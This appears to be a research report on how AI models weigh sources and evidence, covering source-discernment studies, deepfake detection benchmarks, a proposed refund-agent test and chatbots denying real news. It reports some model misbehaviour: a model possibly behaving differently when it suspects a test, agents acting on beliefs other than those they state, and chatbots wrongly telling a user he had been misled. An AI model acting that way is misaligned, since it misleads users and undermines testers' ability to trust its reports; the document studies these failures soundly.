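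Results on truth varied more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lowest on both truth discernment (−0.25) and correct defense (53%), and GPT-5 scored highest (0.22 and 92%). Across all trials, models that started with a wrong answer moved away from the truth slightly more often (22.1% of trials) than towards it (21.3%).

Truth discernment rose in all four comparisons of an older model with a newer one, but source discernment rose in one, fell in one and didn't change significantly in the other two. A model with more general knowledge can detect an absurd number even if it has no information about the newspaper that printed it.

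Source discernment stayed near zero even when the researchers told two of the models that they had searched the web themselves and had either verified the statement or found it in a search result. This tested whether the original prompt might have sounded like hearsay, since a user merely asserts that a newspaper said something, and a model might reasonably doubt it.

Learn2Discern has other limits. It covers only numeric questions and news sites, and the newest model it tests is GPT-5, from 2025. Its main correlation pools questions whose answers differ greatly in size, so much of the variation in how far answers change comes from the question. This would hide some real sensitivity to sources. Comparisons within a question avoid this problem, but they also come out near chance.

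The researchers also made a source's reliability unrelated to accuracy, so a false number was as likely to come from a good newspaper as from a bad one. This separated the effects of reliability and accuracy, but it meant that a model lost no accuracy by ignoring the source. It also produced statements that no reputable newspaper would print, which a model might reasonably doubt whatever source was named.

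### Misjudging a source, or not using the judgement

A model can show low source discernment because it misjudges which sources are reliable, or because it judges them well enough but doesn't use that judgement. Better source ratings help only with the first problem.

To separate the two, Ashkinaze and colleagues used a prompt that told models to rate the source from 0 to 1 and then update more for reliable sources. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert scores (the maximum is 1), so they were informative but often wrong. The size of the models' updates had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, so the models only partly followed those ratings, even when told to. Source discernment under this prompt, measured against the expert scores, was only 0.089.

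The 0.46 may overstate how closely the models' updates followed their source ratings. The models rated each source after seeing its claim, so an absurd claim could have lowered both the rating and the update. There is some evidence of this. If the models had given each site one fixed rating and updated only on that, their updates should have correlated with expert scores at roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19, which is twice the correlation found. On the other hand, even an ideal model would fall short of 1, because the size of its update would also depend on how far the claim was from its first answer.

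A model can misjudge sources by distrusting too many of them. In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave three models the homepage text of 2,302 news sites and compared the models' verdicts with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets. The models agreed with 85% to 97% of NewsGuard's "unreliable" verdicts. But GPT-4o mini called 33% of the sites NewsGuard rated reliable unreliable, and all three models made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites than with others.

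### Invented sources, track records and mastheads

What a model learned about a real news site in training can affect how much weight it gives that site. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) removed this influence by inventing both the sources and the facts. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event, and asked which detail was right. They then measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they added source names to the tables.

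Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which fits the popularity effect in Learn2Discern.

Repetition could reverse this order. When a social media user's table appeared twice, with the same user named both times, preferences shifted by an average of 30 points and every model favoured the repeated claim over the government's. When two different users each had a table, the shift was 34 points. It was only 6 points when a single table named both users, so the models were responding mostly to repeated text and very little to the number of people behind it. Further training of one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

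A source's track record is better evidence than its type. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 fictional cases. In one, two observers disagree about which cabinet holds a binder. One observer was right in 7 of 8 checked reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked models which observer had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which cabinet the evidence favoured. They then swapped the two records to see whether the models' choice of cabinet changed.

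They also varied the quality of the evidence by hiding part of the label that identified the object. To vary its independence, they had a second message either copy the first message's evidence or use a separate record. The table gives results for five of the 13 models. The last three columns show changes in the models' choices, in percentage points.

| Model | Identifies the better record | Swapping the records | Complete rather than partial label | Separate record rather than copy |
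|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 4.8 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 12.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 8.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 9.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 20.0 |

All five models could identify the observer with the better record, but the record's effect on their choices ranged from none to determining them completely. This isolates the second failure, not using the judgement. If nothing else favours either cabinet, the records make the better observer's answer seven times as likely as the other's, so a model that has to choose should always choose the better observer's answer, as GPT-6 Sol did. But a forced choice can't distinguish a model that gives its answer a 51% probability from one that gives it 99%, so even a perfect score here doesn't show that a model gives a source the right weight.

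Restating the relevant facts just before the question was enough to make some models' answers depend more on the records. In Qwen3.5-27B, it raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to 26. Organising the facts by source and adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect to 64. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They made screenshots of six neutral news articles under the mastheads of eight real outlets, and asked whether each was "a credible, trustworthy news source". Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores for "Yes" and "No" implied a 99.8% probability of "Yes" for the New York Times and 1% for the National Enquirer. The ranking correlated at 0.88 with professional ratings, although with only eight outlets the true figure could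 be from 0.26 to 1. A logo with no readable name produced much of the effect.

The researchers then wrote a well-sourced and a badly sourced version of each article. The masthead affected the credibility score about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing did. A badly sourced article under a respected masthead got an 83% "Yes", while a well-sourced one under a tabloid masthead got 27%. But when the model was asked whether the article cited specific named sources, its answers depended on the text, and the masthead had almost no effect. Across seven models, the ratio of the masthead's effect to the content's effect ranged from 0.44 to 3.44, and the masthead had the larger effect in five of them.

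The question in that comparison was about the news source, so it is reasonable for the source's name to matter more than one article. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would believe what the article said.

### Why the results differ

In Liao and Cao's study, an outlet's name takes a model from 1% to 99.8%, while in Learn2Discern it hardly matters. The most likely explanation for this apparent contradiction is that the models were answering different questions. A model asked about an outlet can draw on what it has learned about the outlet's reputation, but it makes little use of that knowledge when asked for the number of countries in Africa. Liao and Cao also chose eight famous outlets, mostly with very good or very bad reputations, while many of the sites in Learn2Discern are obscure.

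The other two studies show a similar gap between the judgements models report and the ones they use. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which source was more credible and compared the answers with the models' choices when tables conflicted. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the answers and choices went in significantly opposite directions. In the cases written by Zhang, Jiang and Lu, a model's near-perfect answers about track records did not predict how it would choose.

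Results on repetition vary more between studies. Repetition reversed preferences in all 13 open models that Schuster and colleagues tested. In the fictional cases, repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2 points, while it changed Claude Opus 4.7's by 17 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 23 in the opposite direction. The studies used different models and formats, so it isn't clear which explains the difference.

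Learn2Discern's finding that newer models are no better with sources may also be out of date, since GPT-6 Sol made full use of track records that GPT-5.4 barely used. But the prompt supplied those records, and a model that uses them may still neglect a newspaper's reputation when it has to recall it from training.

A model's trust in a source can also depend on the subject, which a single trust score for the source would miss. In an experiment from *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), one villager forecast a river's level correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10. All six models trusted the better forecaster more on new river forecasts. Five also trusted him more when he gave a natural explanation for an event such as a fever, but hardly more when he blamed spirits.

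### Varying the kind of evidence

These experiments vary the speaker, the speaker's track record or the quality of an article. A refund agent also needs to give the right weight to a photo, a voice message or a scanned invoice, depending on when it was made and how it arrived. A test of this would have to vary the kind of evidence, its date and its channel while keeping the claim the same. No published benchmark seems to do this, though several come close.

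- The cases by Zhang, Jiang and Lu mention photographs, logs, documents and audio recordings, but only as descriptions in text. The comparison is between complete and partial labels, not between a photo and a document.
- *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) and *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) set real images against text and vary how clear the evidence is. A fabricated photo can be perfectly clear.
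- *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) examines whether people and models can identify synthetic images of legal evidence, which is a separate skill from deciding how far an image should change a belief.
- Guan holds the claim fixed and asks for a credence from 0 to 100, but all the evidence is testimony in text.

The missing test could start with 50 private claims that no model can have seen in training, such as a claim that a certain parcel arrived crushed. For each claim, the testers would prepare a photo, a voice recording, a scanned document and a written report that support it equally clearly. They should crush a real box and photograph it, because a model might notice flaws in a generated picture. Each item would carry an old or a recent date and come from the claimant, a third party such as the courier, or an anonymous account. The four formats, two dates and three senders make 24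 combinations, so 50 claims would need 1,200 trials for each wording of the question, far fewer than in Learn2Discern.

Each trial would have four steps:

1. State the claim, without the item, and ask how probable it is.
2. In a new conversation, state the claim, add the item with its date and channel, and ask again.
3. In a third conversation, ask what the item shows, and set the trial aside if the model misreads it.
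4. Divide the odds from step 2 by the odds from step 1, and compare the result with the target for that combination.

Step 1 has to include the claimant's statement, or the test would count the statement's effect as trust in the photo. Without step 3, a model that couldn't make out the crushed box would look like one that distrusted photos. Models often get less from an image than from the same facts in words. In one set of tests in *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026), nine of ten models corrected a false thought significantly more often when the contrary evidence was text rather than an image, by an average of 35.5 points.

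The target has to be a likelihood ratio, whereas the estimates from audits and surveys are shares. If f is the share of such items that are fabricated, and authentic items come only with true claims, then

target ratio = [(1 − f) / f] / odds before the item

If the model starts at even odds and one item in five is fabricated, the target is 4, which should move the model from 50% to 80%. The next table uses illustrative numbers, and the model starts at 50% in every row.

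| Evidence and channel | Model's credence | Implied ratio | Target ratio | Target credence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo from the claimant | 92% | 11.5 | 4 | 80% | Over-trusts |
| Scanned document from the claimant | 70% | 2.3 | 4 | 80% | Under-trusts |
| The same photo from the courier | 92% | 11.5 | 40 | 97.6% | Under-trusts |

The model gives the claimant's photo almost three times as much weight as it should, and the document little more than half as much. An average would hide both errors, because the mean credence in the first two rows is 81%, almost exactly the target. The model in the third row ignores the channel, so it gives the photo the same weight whoever sends it. That is too much weight when the claimant sends it and too little when the courier does.

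The same test can expose a bad correction. Suppose someone adds a warning about fakes that divides every implied ratio by 2.9. With the claimant's photo, the model's confidence is now 80%, which is the target. But the document's ratio falls to 0.8, so the model is less confident with the document (45%) than without it (50%), even though the document supports the claim. If we measure each error as the distance between the logarithms of the implied and target ratios, the average error over the claimant's two items is 0.80 both before and after the warning. The courier's photo, which the model already under-trusted, now gets a tenth of the weight it should. The warning has produced blanket distrust, but a test that used only claimants' photos would have rated it a complete success.

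### Getting the measurement wrong

Small changes in wording can change the result. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes nine open models that learned a rate in different ways and were then given new evidence. On one of two questions with the same correct answer, no amount of new evidence moved the belief, while on the other the belief counted as much as 54 observations. Larger models did no better. Testers should therefore use several wordings, keep each one the same before and after the evidence, and report how much the results vary.

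The model's prior knowledge of the claim is another problem. If it already reports 100%, supporting evidence cannot raise the number, as *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out, and the implied ratio is undefined. Rounding also matters near the ends of the scale, where moving from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds. Private claims that start between about 20% and 80% avoid most of these problems. Guan planned to use that range, but the models assigned spiritual explanations probabilities between 0% and 7% before anyone had endorsed them.

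Calculating the likelihood ratio from the model's credences before and after it sees the evidence is safer than asking the model for the ratio directly. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that a version of the direct method, tried in a forecasting system, produced inflated weights that often pointed in the wrong direction.

A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. A prompt that presents a photo and asks how probable the claim is doesn't look much like a customer-service chat, and the model could take the question as a hint that the photo is fake. Testers can reduce this risk by putting each item in its own realistic refund conversation, among ordinary requests. If the model writes out its reasoning, they can also compare trials where the reasoning mentions a test with trials where it doesn't, though the model may suspect a test without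 mentioning it.

Finally, a model may act on a different belief from the one it states. For example, a refund agent could call a notice untrustworthy and follow it anyway. Testers can measure the belief behind an action by telling the agent how much each kind of mistake costs and varying the amounts. Suppose the agent states a credence of 92% but stops paying refunds once a wrong payment costs more than three times as much as a wrong refusal. By the cost comparison from the parcel case, it is acting on a credence of 75%, and the shop's losses depend on that credence rather than the stated one.

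## Testing whether a model can tell real images from generated ones

How much a photo should change a model's beliefs depends partly on how well the model can spot fakes. Testers measure this by showing the model real and generated images one at a time and asking whether each is real. The set has to contain both kinds, since a model could pass a test of only fakes by calling every image fake. The real and generated images should also show similar subjects. If all the real photos showed parcels and all the generated ones showed kittens, a model could score perfectly just by recognizing the subject.

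The hit and false-alarm rates then give d′, which measures the judge's ability to tell real images from generated ones, and c, which measures its bias toward calling images real or fake. A positive c means the judge leans toward calling images real.

### Dented cars and spoiled food

*Can You Trust What You See?* describes SLED-1400, a set of images like those people submit in small disputes. The researchers collected 200 real photos in ten categories, including car damage, spoiled food, torn clothes, parcels on doorsteps and receipts, and left out anything that looked professional. GPT-4o then described each photo, and six image generators each made a picture from the description. The researchers did not hand-pick the resulting 1,200 fakes.

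The researchers recruited 136 adults without forensic training. Each judged ten real and ten generated images and could answer "unsure". Four models judged all 1,400 images. The participants called 35.8% of the real photos fake and caught 65.4% of the fakes. None of the models called any real photo fake, but they caught only 32% to 58% of the fakes. The share they caught depended mostly on the generator. On average, they caught 97.6% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus and 5.9% of those from Gemini 3 Pro Image, the hardest of the six generators to detect.

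When real and fake images count equally, every model did better than people. The models scored between 66% and 79%, and people scored 64.8%. GPT-5.1's overall accuracy was 42%, against 65% for people, but these two figures aren't directly comparable because six-sevenths of the images GPT-5.1 judged were fake, while the people saw equal numbers of real and fake images.

People could tell the hardest generator's images from real photos slightly better than chance (a d′ of about 0.3). They called 48.5% of the fakes "fake" but only 35.8% of the real photos, and someone who was only guessing would call both "fake" equally often. The researchers also describe the 48.5% as indistinguishable from chance because it is close to 50%, but the correct comparison is with 35.8%. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL caught 1.5% and 1% of the same fakes, and may have had no ability to detect them. A model with no false alarms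 in 200 real photos could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 1.5%, and flagging images at random at that rate would catch as many fakes as these two models did. Gemini 3 Flash caught 14%, which is too many for random flagging at that rate to explain.

A single d′ for the whole set would also be misleading. The researchers combined each verdict with the model's stated confidence to make a suspicion score. If those scores followed bell curves, Gemini 3 Flash's d′ of about 3, calculated from its overall rates, would correspond to an AUC of 0.98, but the actual AUC was only 0.81. The bell-curve assumption fails because some fakes are very easy to detect and others are nearly undetectable, so testers should report results for each generator separately.

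That AUC is still higher than the 0.69 for people, and the researchers conclude that the models have more information than their verdicts reflect. Most of the models show little sign of this. Gemini 3 Flash caught 57.8% of the fakes with no false alarms, so those fakes already rank above every real photo. To reach an AUC of 0.81, it needs to rank the remaining fakes above real photos only about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The same calculation gives 52% for Gemini 3 Pro, 63% for GPT-5.1 and 42% for Qwen3-VL. Lowering the threshold for calling an image fake would therefore help GPT-5.1 somewhat and the others hardly at all, at least if the threshold is based on the models' stated confidence.

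Asking several models doesn't help much either. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with about 10% if their mistakes had been independent. Some of this overlap arises because certain generators' images fool everyone. People's mistakes overlapped much less with the models', so adding a human check helps more than adding a second model.

### Nineteen models and 1,667 adults

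*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 198 portraits. A third were real photographs, and ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 had generated the rest in July 2025 as versions of the same faces. In an earlier study, 1,667 adults had each judged 20 portraits from the same pool. Both the adults and the models first saw four labelled examples, two real and two AI-generated.

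The table shows all the adults as one group and four of the models. Some values come from applying the formulas for d′ and c to the published rates.

| Judge | Real photos accepted | AI portraits caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 85.7% | 84.7% | 2.09 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 87.1% | 3.13 | 0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.3% | 100% | 3.41 | −0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.8% | 96.2% | 1.27 | −1.10 |
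| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.5% | 18.2% | 1.11 | 1.45 |

Claude Opus 4.8 called most real photos fake, and Llama 4 Maverick called most fakes real. Their d′ values are almost the same, so they were about equally bad at telling real from fake. A test with only fakes would have ranked Opus 4.8 above GPT-5.6 Sol, and a test with only real photos would have rated Llama 4 Maverick as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol.

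The two best models were clearly better than people at telling real portraits from generated ones. Adults in their 20s, the best age group, had a d′ of about 2.4, and those in their 60s had 0.9. But people of every age had a c near zero, while the 19 models ranged from −1.10 to +1.45. Claude Fable 5 had the highest d′ but flagged 15 of the 66 real photos as fake, so it scored 88.6% when real and fake images counted equally, about the same as people in their 20s (88.5%).

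The models' answers were also unstable. Kim and colleagues ran the test six times with different labelled examples, and on average a model changed its answer at least once on 25.7% of the images. That figure overstates the effect of changing the examples once. Between one pair of runs, the four models they examined more closely changed 7% to 14% of their answers. When the researchers repeated an identical prompt, the same models changed 1.5% to 12%. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, most of the instability was therefore random variation unrelated to the examples. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged 92.1% over five runs, fell to 84.5% in one of them, so a single run is not enough to rank models.

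A model's explanation doesn't help readers check its verdict. When models said a face was too smooth, their accuracy was 24 points higher than usual on AI portraits and 78 points lower on real ones. Models mostly gave this reason when they answered "AI", whether or not that answer was right. On SLED-1400, 96% of GPT-5.1's reasons for calling an image real were stock phrases such as "no AI artifacts visible".

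Stated confidence has varied more in how well it matches accuracy. On SLED-1400, GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time at level 7. In the portrait study, most models from June 2026 were overconfident, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had an average confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy.

### What an alarm is worth, and an all-clear

With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, a model's verdicts have these likelihood ratios:

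ratio for "fake" = H / F

ratio for "real" = (1 − F) / (1 − H)

Here the first ratio favours the image being fake, and the second favours it being real. Claude Fable 5 flagged every AI portrait and 22.7% of real photos, so the ratio for its flags is 4.4. The table shows how often those flags would be right among 1,000 images at two base rates.

| Fakes among 1,000 images | Fakes caught | Real photos flagged | Alarms that are right |
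|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 20 | 223 | 8% |
| 500 (50%) | 500 | 114 | 81% |

A test with equal numbers of real and fake images would therefore make the model's alarms look trustworthy, but in a queue where 2% of photos are fake, 11 out of 12 alarms would be wrong. With GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, 54% of the alarms in that queue would be right, even though it has the lower d′. That figure is uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm in 66 photos. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be 8%, in which case only 18% of the alarms would be right.

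Claude Fable 5's verdict of "real" is much stronger evidence than its verdict of "fake". It missed none of 132 fakes, so its true miss rate is probably below 2.3%. It called 77.3% of real images real, so it is probably at least 34 times as likely to call a real image real as it is a fake one. These figures apply only to portraits like those in the test, from generators that were a year old at the time.

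The models tested on SLED-1400 show the opposite pattern. On images from the generator that was hardest to detect, they caught 5.9% of fakes on average and raised no false alarms, so a "real" verdict has a ratio of 1 / (1 − 0.059), or about 1.06. An agent that is 50% confident in a photo should be only 51.5% confident after one of these models calls it real. For Qwen-Image-Plus, the ratio for a "real" verdict is about 42. Cheats can choose their generator, so a shop should assume they use the hardest to detect of those they can easily get. In the parcel case, where the agent was 75% confident after seeing the photo, a "real" verdict should then raise its confidence to only 76%.

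An alarm from these models is better evidence, but not proof. If the true false-alarm rate is 1.5%, the highest plausible rate after testing 200 real photos, an alarm is only about 4 times as likely for an image from the hardest generator as for a real photo.

### Screenshots, scans, video and voices

*TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images that contain a lot of text. Four-fifths are screenshots, and the rest are scans or photos of paper documents. The d′, c and ratios below are calculated from the published rates.

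| Model | Real accepted | Fakes caught | d′ | c | Ratio for "real" | Ratio for "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 37.8% | 1.63 | 1.13 | 1.6 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.8% | 50.9% | 2.28 | 1.12 | 2.0 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.4% | 55.1% | 1.63 | 0.69 | 2.1 | 8 |

Gemini 3 Pro caught 17 percentage points more fakes than GPT-5.4 because it labeled items fake more readily. The two models had the same d′, a measure of how well they distinguish real from fake. All three models tended to answer "real", and that verdict from any of them at most about doubles the odds that a document is genuine.

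The same study found that most specialised image detectors became less accurate as the amount of text in an image grew, which the researchers called the "Text Density Curse". *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in several detectors at their standard thresholds. When the researchers adjusted the threshold for each level of text so that each detector always accepted 95% of real images, most detectors improved as text increased. B-Free, for example, caught 43% of fakes in areas without text and 59% in areas full of it, with its threshold lowered from 0.78 to 0.21. Dense text had lowered its scores for real and fake documents alike, so the standard threshold missed more fakes even though the detector could still tell the two apart. *Beyond Natural Images* mostly tested different detectors from *TextFake*, so some of the drop in *TextFake* may still be a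 real loss of ability.

Fake documents seem harder to detect overall than fake photos of ordinary scenes. When Fu and colleagues used the same generators to remake camera photos of both, the detectors' average AUC was about seven points lower on the documents. Small edits were even harder to detect. When the image editor Nano Banana 2 changed details such as an amount or a date in a digital document, none of 12 detectors scored above 51.1%, including one trained on documents. This is a worse problem for insurers than wholly generated paperwork, since a fraudster with a genuine invoice may only need to change one number.

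People find receipts hard for a different reason. In SLED-1400, they called 51% of real receipts fake, often because of creases, warping or uneven print, which are normal on thermal paper. Gemini 3 Flash correctly classified 90% of all receipts, real and fake.

In *VideoASMR-Bench*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that people were still better than models at telling real videos from generated ones. The test used close-up clips, with sound, of people cutting, tapping and brushing things. Ten people were right 87.5% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, was right 70.6% of the time. The models mostly leaned towards answering "real". Some of their apparent skill came from reading watermarks, since removing these lowered their scores by about 30 points on average.

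In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) used OpenAI's generator Sora to make 20 videos illustrating false news claims. They removed the watermarks and asked chatbots "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-made in 95% of its answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. The test included no real videos, so it couldn't measure how often the chatbots mistake real videos for AI-made ones. It also counted refusals to answer as failures, although saying "I can't tell" does less harm than calling a fake video real.

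The evidence on voices is thinner and comes from older open models. *Investigating the Viability of Employing Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that two of them, Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN, did little better than chance at spotting fake speech without extra training. One trained version of Qwen2-Audio was then 90% accurate on a standard test set but only 36% accurate on recordings from the internet. It probably hadn't learned to tell real speech from fake. Its macro-F1, which weights real and fake speech equally, was 0.48 on the first set and 0.26 on the second, almost exactly what a model with those accuracies would score by giving every clip the same answer.

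Answers in the wrong format can also distort a result. In *Audio Language Model for Deepfake Detection Grounded in Acoustic Chain-of-Thought* (2026), an untrained Qwen2-Audio scored below random guessing because it often replied "unknown" or in an unusable form, and the researchers counted those replies as wrong. Testers should report such replies separately from wrong verdicts.

### Pictures from the news

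Journalists and fact-checkers have tested chatbots on the kinds of pictures that readers ask about. These tests are small, and most include either only real pictures or mostly false ones, so each measures one kind of error.

In August 2025, CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reported a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Researchers gave seven chatbots ten photos by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of the 280 answers correctly identified the place, date and photographer. Every chatbot called at least one of the real photos AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so with six of the ten.

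GPT-5 called a Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza AI-generated because its search hadn't found the picture in any reputable outlet. A failed search is evidence against a photo only if the search would probably have found a real one. These chatbots mostly searched for their own written descriptions of the picture, which could fit many other photos. An agent that reasons this way would reject almost every honest customer's photo, because those photos haven't appeared in the news.

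Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found mostly the opposite error. From February 2026, it asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok about claims it was checking, just before publishing its own articles and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Of the 33 from before publication, 14 involved fake pictures or videos that a chatbot accepted as real, and about ten involved authentic footage that a chatbot matched to the wrong event. A chatbot called real footage AI-generated in only one case. The footage showed a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates, and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the mistake after Full Fact published its fact-check.

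Those numbers don't show that false alarms are rare. Fact-checkers mostly look into claims that turn out to be false, so the chatbots had few real pictures to wrongly reject. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate. Google objected that the test used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and said that its Gemini website debunked the same claims. OpenAI made a similar objection, and added that the questions contained links to social media posts, not the images. A chatbot that couldn't open a link would have judged the claim without seeing the picture.

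A chatbot may not recognise pictures from its own maker's generator. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) describes a fake photo of a Philippine politician made with Google's image generator. Google's AI search identified the photo as authentic.

Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested specialised detection tools for NewsGuard in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*. They took 15 real images of the war between the United States and Iran from sources such as Reuters and used AI to make two edited versions of each. One version had better lighting and a blurred background, and the other changed what the picture showed, for example by adding a missile strike.

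| Tool | Real images flagged | Images with changed meaning caught | Retouched images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 87% |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 80% |
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 93% |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 | 27% |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 27% |

(NewsGuard gives Hive's count as nine but its rate as 73%, which would be 11.)

Together the tools called 13.3% of the real images AI-made, a figure the article emphasises. Sightengine raised fewer false alarms than AI or Not, but it missed two-thirds of the seriously altered images. Its d′, which accounts for both kinds of error, is about 1.5, compared with about 3.2 for AI or Not. Both values are rough because the test used only 15 images of each type.

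AI or Not scored high, but it also flagged 87% of the images that AI had only retouched. It seems to detect any use of AI, including edits that don't change the meaning of a picture. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the user wants to know. For example, a photo of a crushed box still shows the damage if the customer's phone automatically brightened it.

People can also use a false alarm to spread misinformation. After rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had died in a missile strike, he posted a video of himself in a café. Hive gave it a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, apparently because someone had slightly blurred the background. Social media users shared that result as proof that he was dead.

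### Is out-of-date trust to blame?

If models had learned from old data that fakes are rare, they should lean towards calling images real. In SLED-1400, *TextFake* and *VideoASMR-Bench*, they mostly did. But training models to avoid wrongly accusing people could have the same effect, as *Can You Trust What You See?* also suggests, and these results don't show which explanation is right.

Old data alone does not easily explain the portrait results. Some models leaned strongly towards answering "fake", and two models from the same company could differ greatly. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 32% of the real portraits, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 83%. Sonnet 4.6 also caught 90% of the AI portraits, but it caught only 51% of the fakes in *TextFake*, where it accepted nearly every real image. The prompt may explain part of that difference, because half the labelled examples in the portrait study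 were AI-made, which suggested that fakes would be common.

The style of a photo can affect whether a model judges it to be real. In *LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection* (June 2025), Tariq, Nguyen and colleagues found that Grok 3 accepted all ten ordinary photos of faces but only two of ten polished studio portraits. It also caught none of 30 frames from videos in which software had swapped or reanimated a face. GPT-4o repeatedly mistook AI images in a vintage style for real photographs. A model can therefore be too suspicious of one kind of picture and too trusting of another, and making it more suspicious of all images would lead it to reject more real ones.

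Comparing SLED-1400 with the portrait study also doesn't show that models have gone from trusting images to suspecting them. The portraits came from older generators than the hardest images in SLED-1400, showed faces instead of damaged goods, and were accompanied by labelled examples. The portrait study's improvement between June and July 2026 is better evidence of progress because the images were the same. But the portraits had been online since August 2025, and a public data release identifies the real ones, so some models may have seen the answers in training.

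All these tests also require the model to judge whether an image is genuine, whereas nobody asks a refund agent to do that. Testers could put the same images into realistic refund conversations and compare the agent's payments with its verdicts when asked directly. If the agent recognises a fake when asked but pays the claim anyway, it needs an added step that makes it check. If it misses the fake even when asked, checking the photo again won't help, and the shop needs other evidence, such as the courier's delivery record.

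## When a model takes real news for invention

On January 3, 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Brian Barrett, an editor at the magazine Wired, asked several chatbots about it. "That didn't happen," ChatGPT answered. According to *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, ChatGPT also attributed the confusion to "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". Perplexity, an AI search engine, replied that such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

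ChatGPT and Perplexity told a user that somebody had probably fooled him, when he was right. They were too suspicious, whereas a refund agent that accepts a fake photo is too trusting, but both errors can come from the same gap in a model's knowledge. A model can't check events after its cutoff against what it learned in training, so a surprising true report and an invented one can look alike.

### Two days later, the right answer

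Wired called the false denials "expected behavior" for models with old training data. The version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes that explanation. When the Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center attributed the earlier failure to how the system determines when to search. Searches are slow and expensive, and chatbot companies use automated routing to decide which questions need one.

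This evidence comes from only one question asked at different times, and something else may have changed in between. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading Barrett's query and thought OpenAI had already patched the problem. But accurate reports were already online when Barrett asked, so a search would probably have found them. Any fix may also have been incomplete. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, describes ChatGPT still disputing the capture that spring.

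Perplexity's explanation is more worrying. A spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on it. A system that works this way does the least checking on the most surprising claims, where checking is most useful.

### Where a model's memory stops

A model that knew exactly where its knowledge ended could at least recognise which events were too recent for it to remember. Two benchmarks show that models often misjudge where their knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, such as the date of an actor's death, and looks for the points at which their answers suddenly get worse. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asks models for 2,226 dated American economic statistics, share prices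 and interest-rate decisions and, in a separate prompt, whether they know each figure.

The table's last column shows the cutoff the model gave when asked, for the news questions, and roughly when the model stopped claiming to know the figures, for the financial questions.

| Model and subject | Knowledge ends, as measured | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
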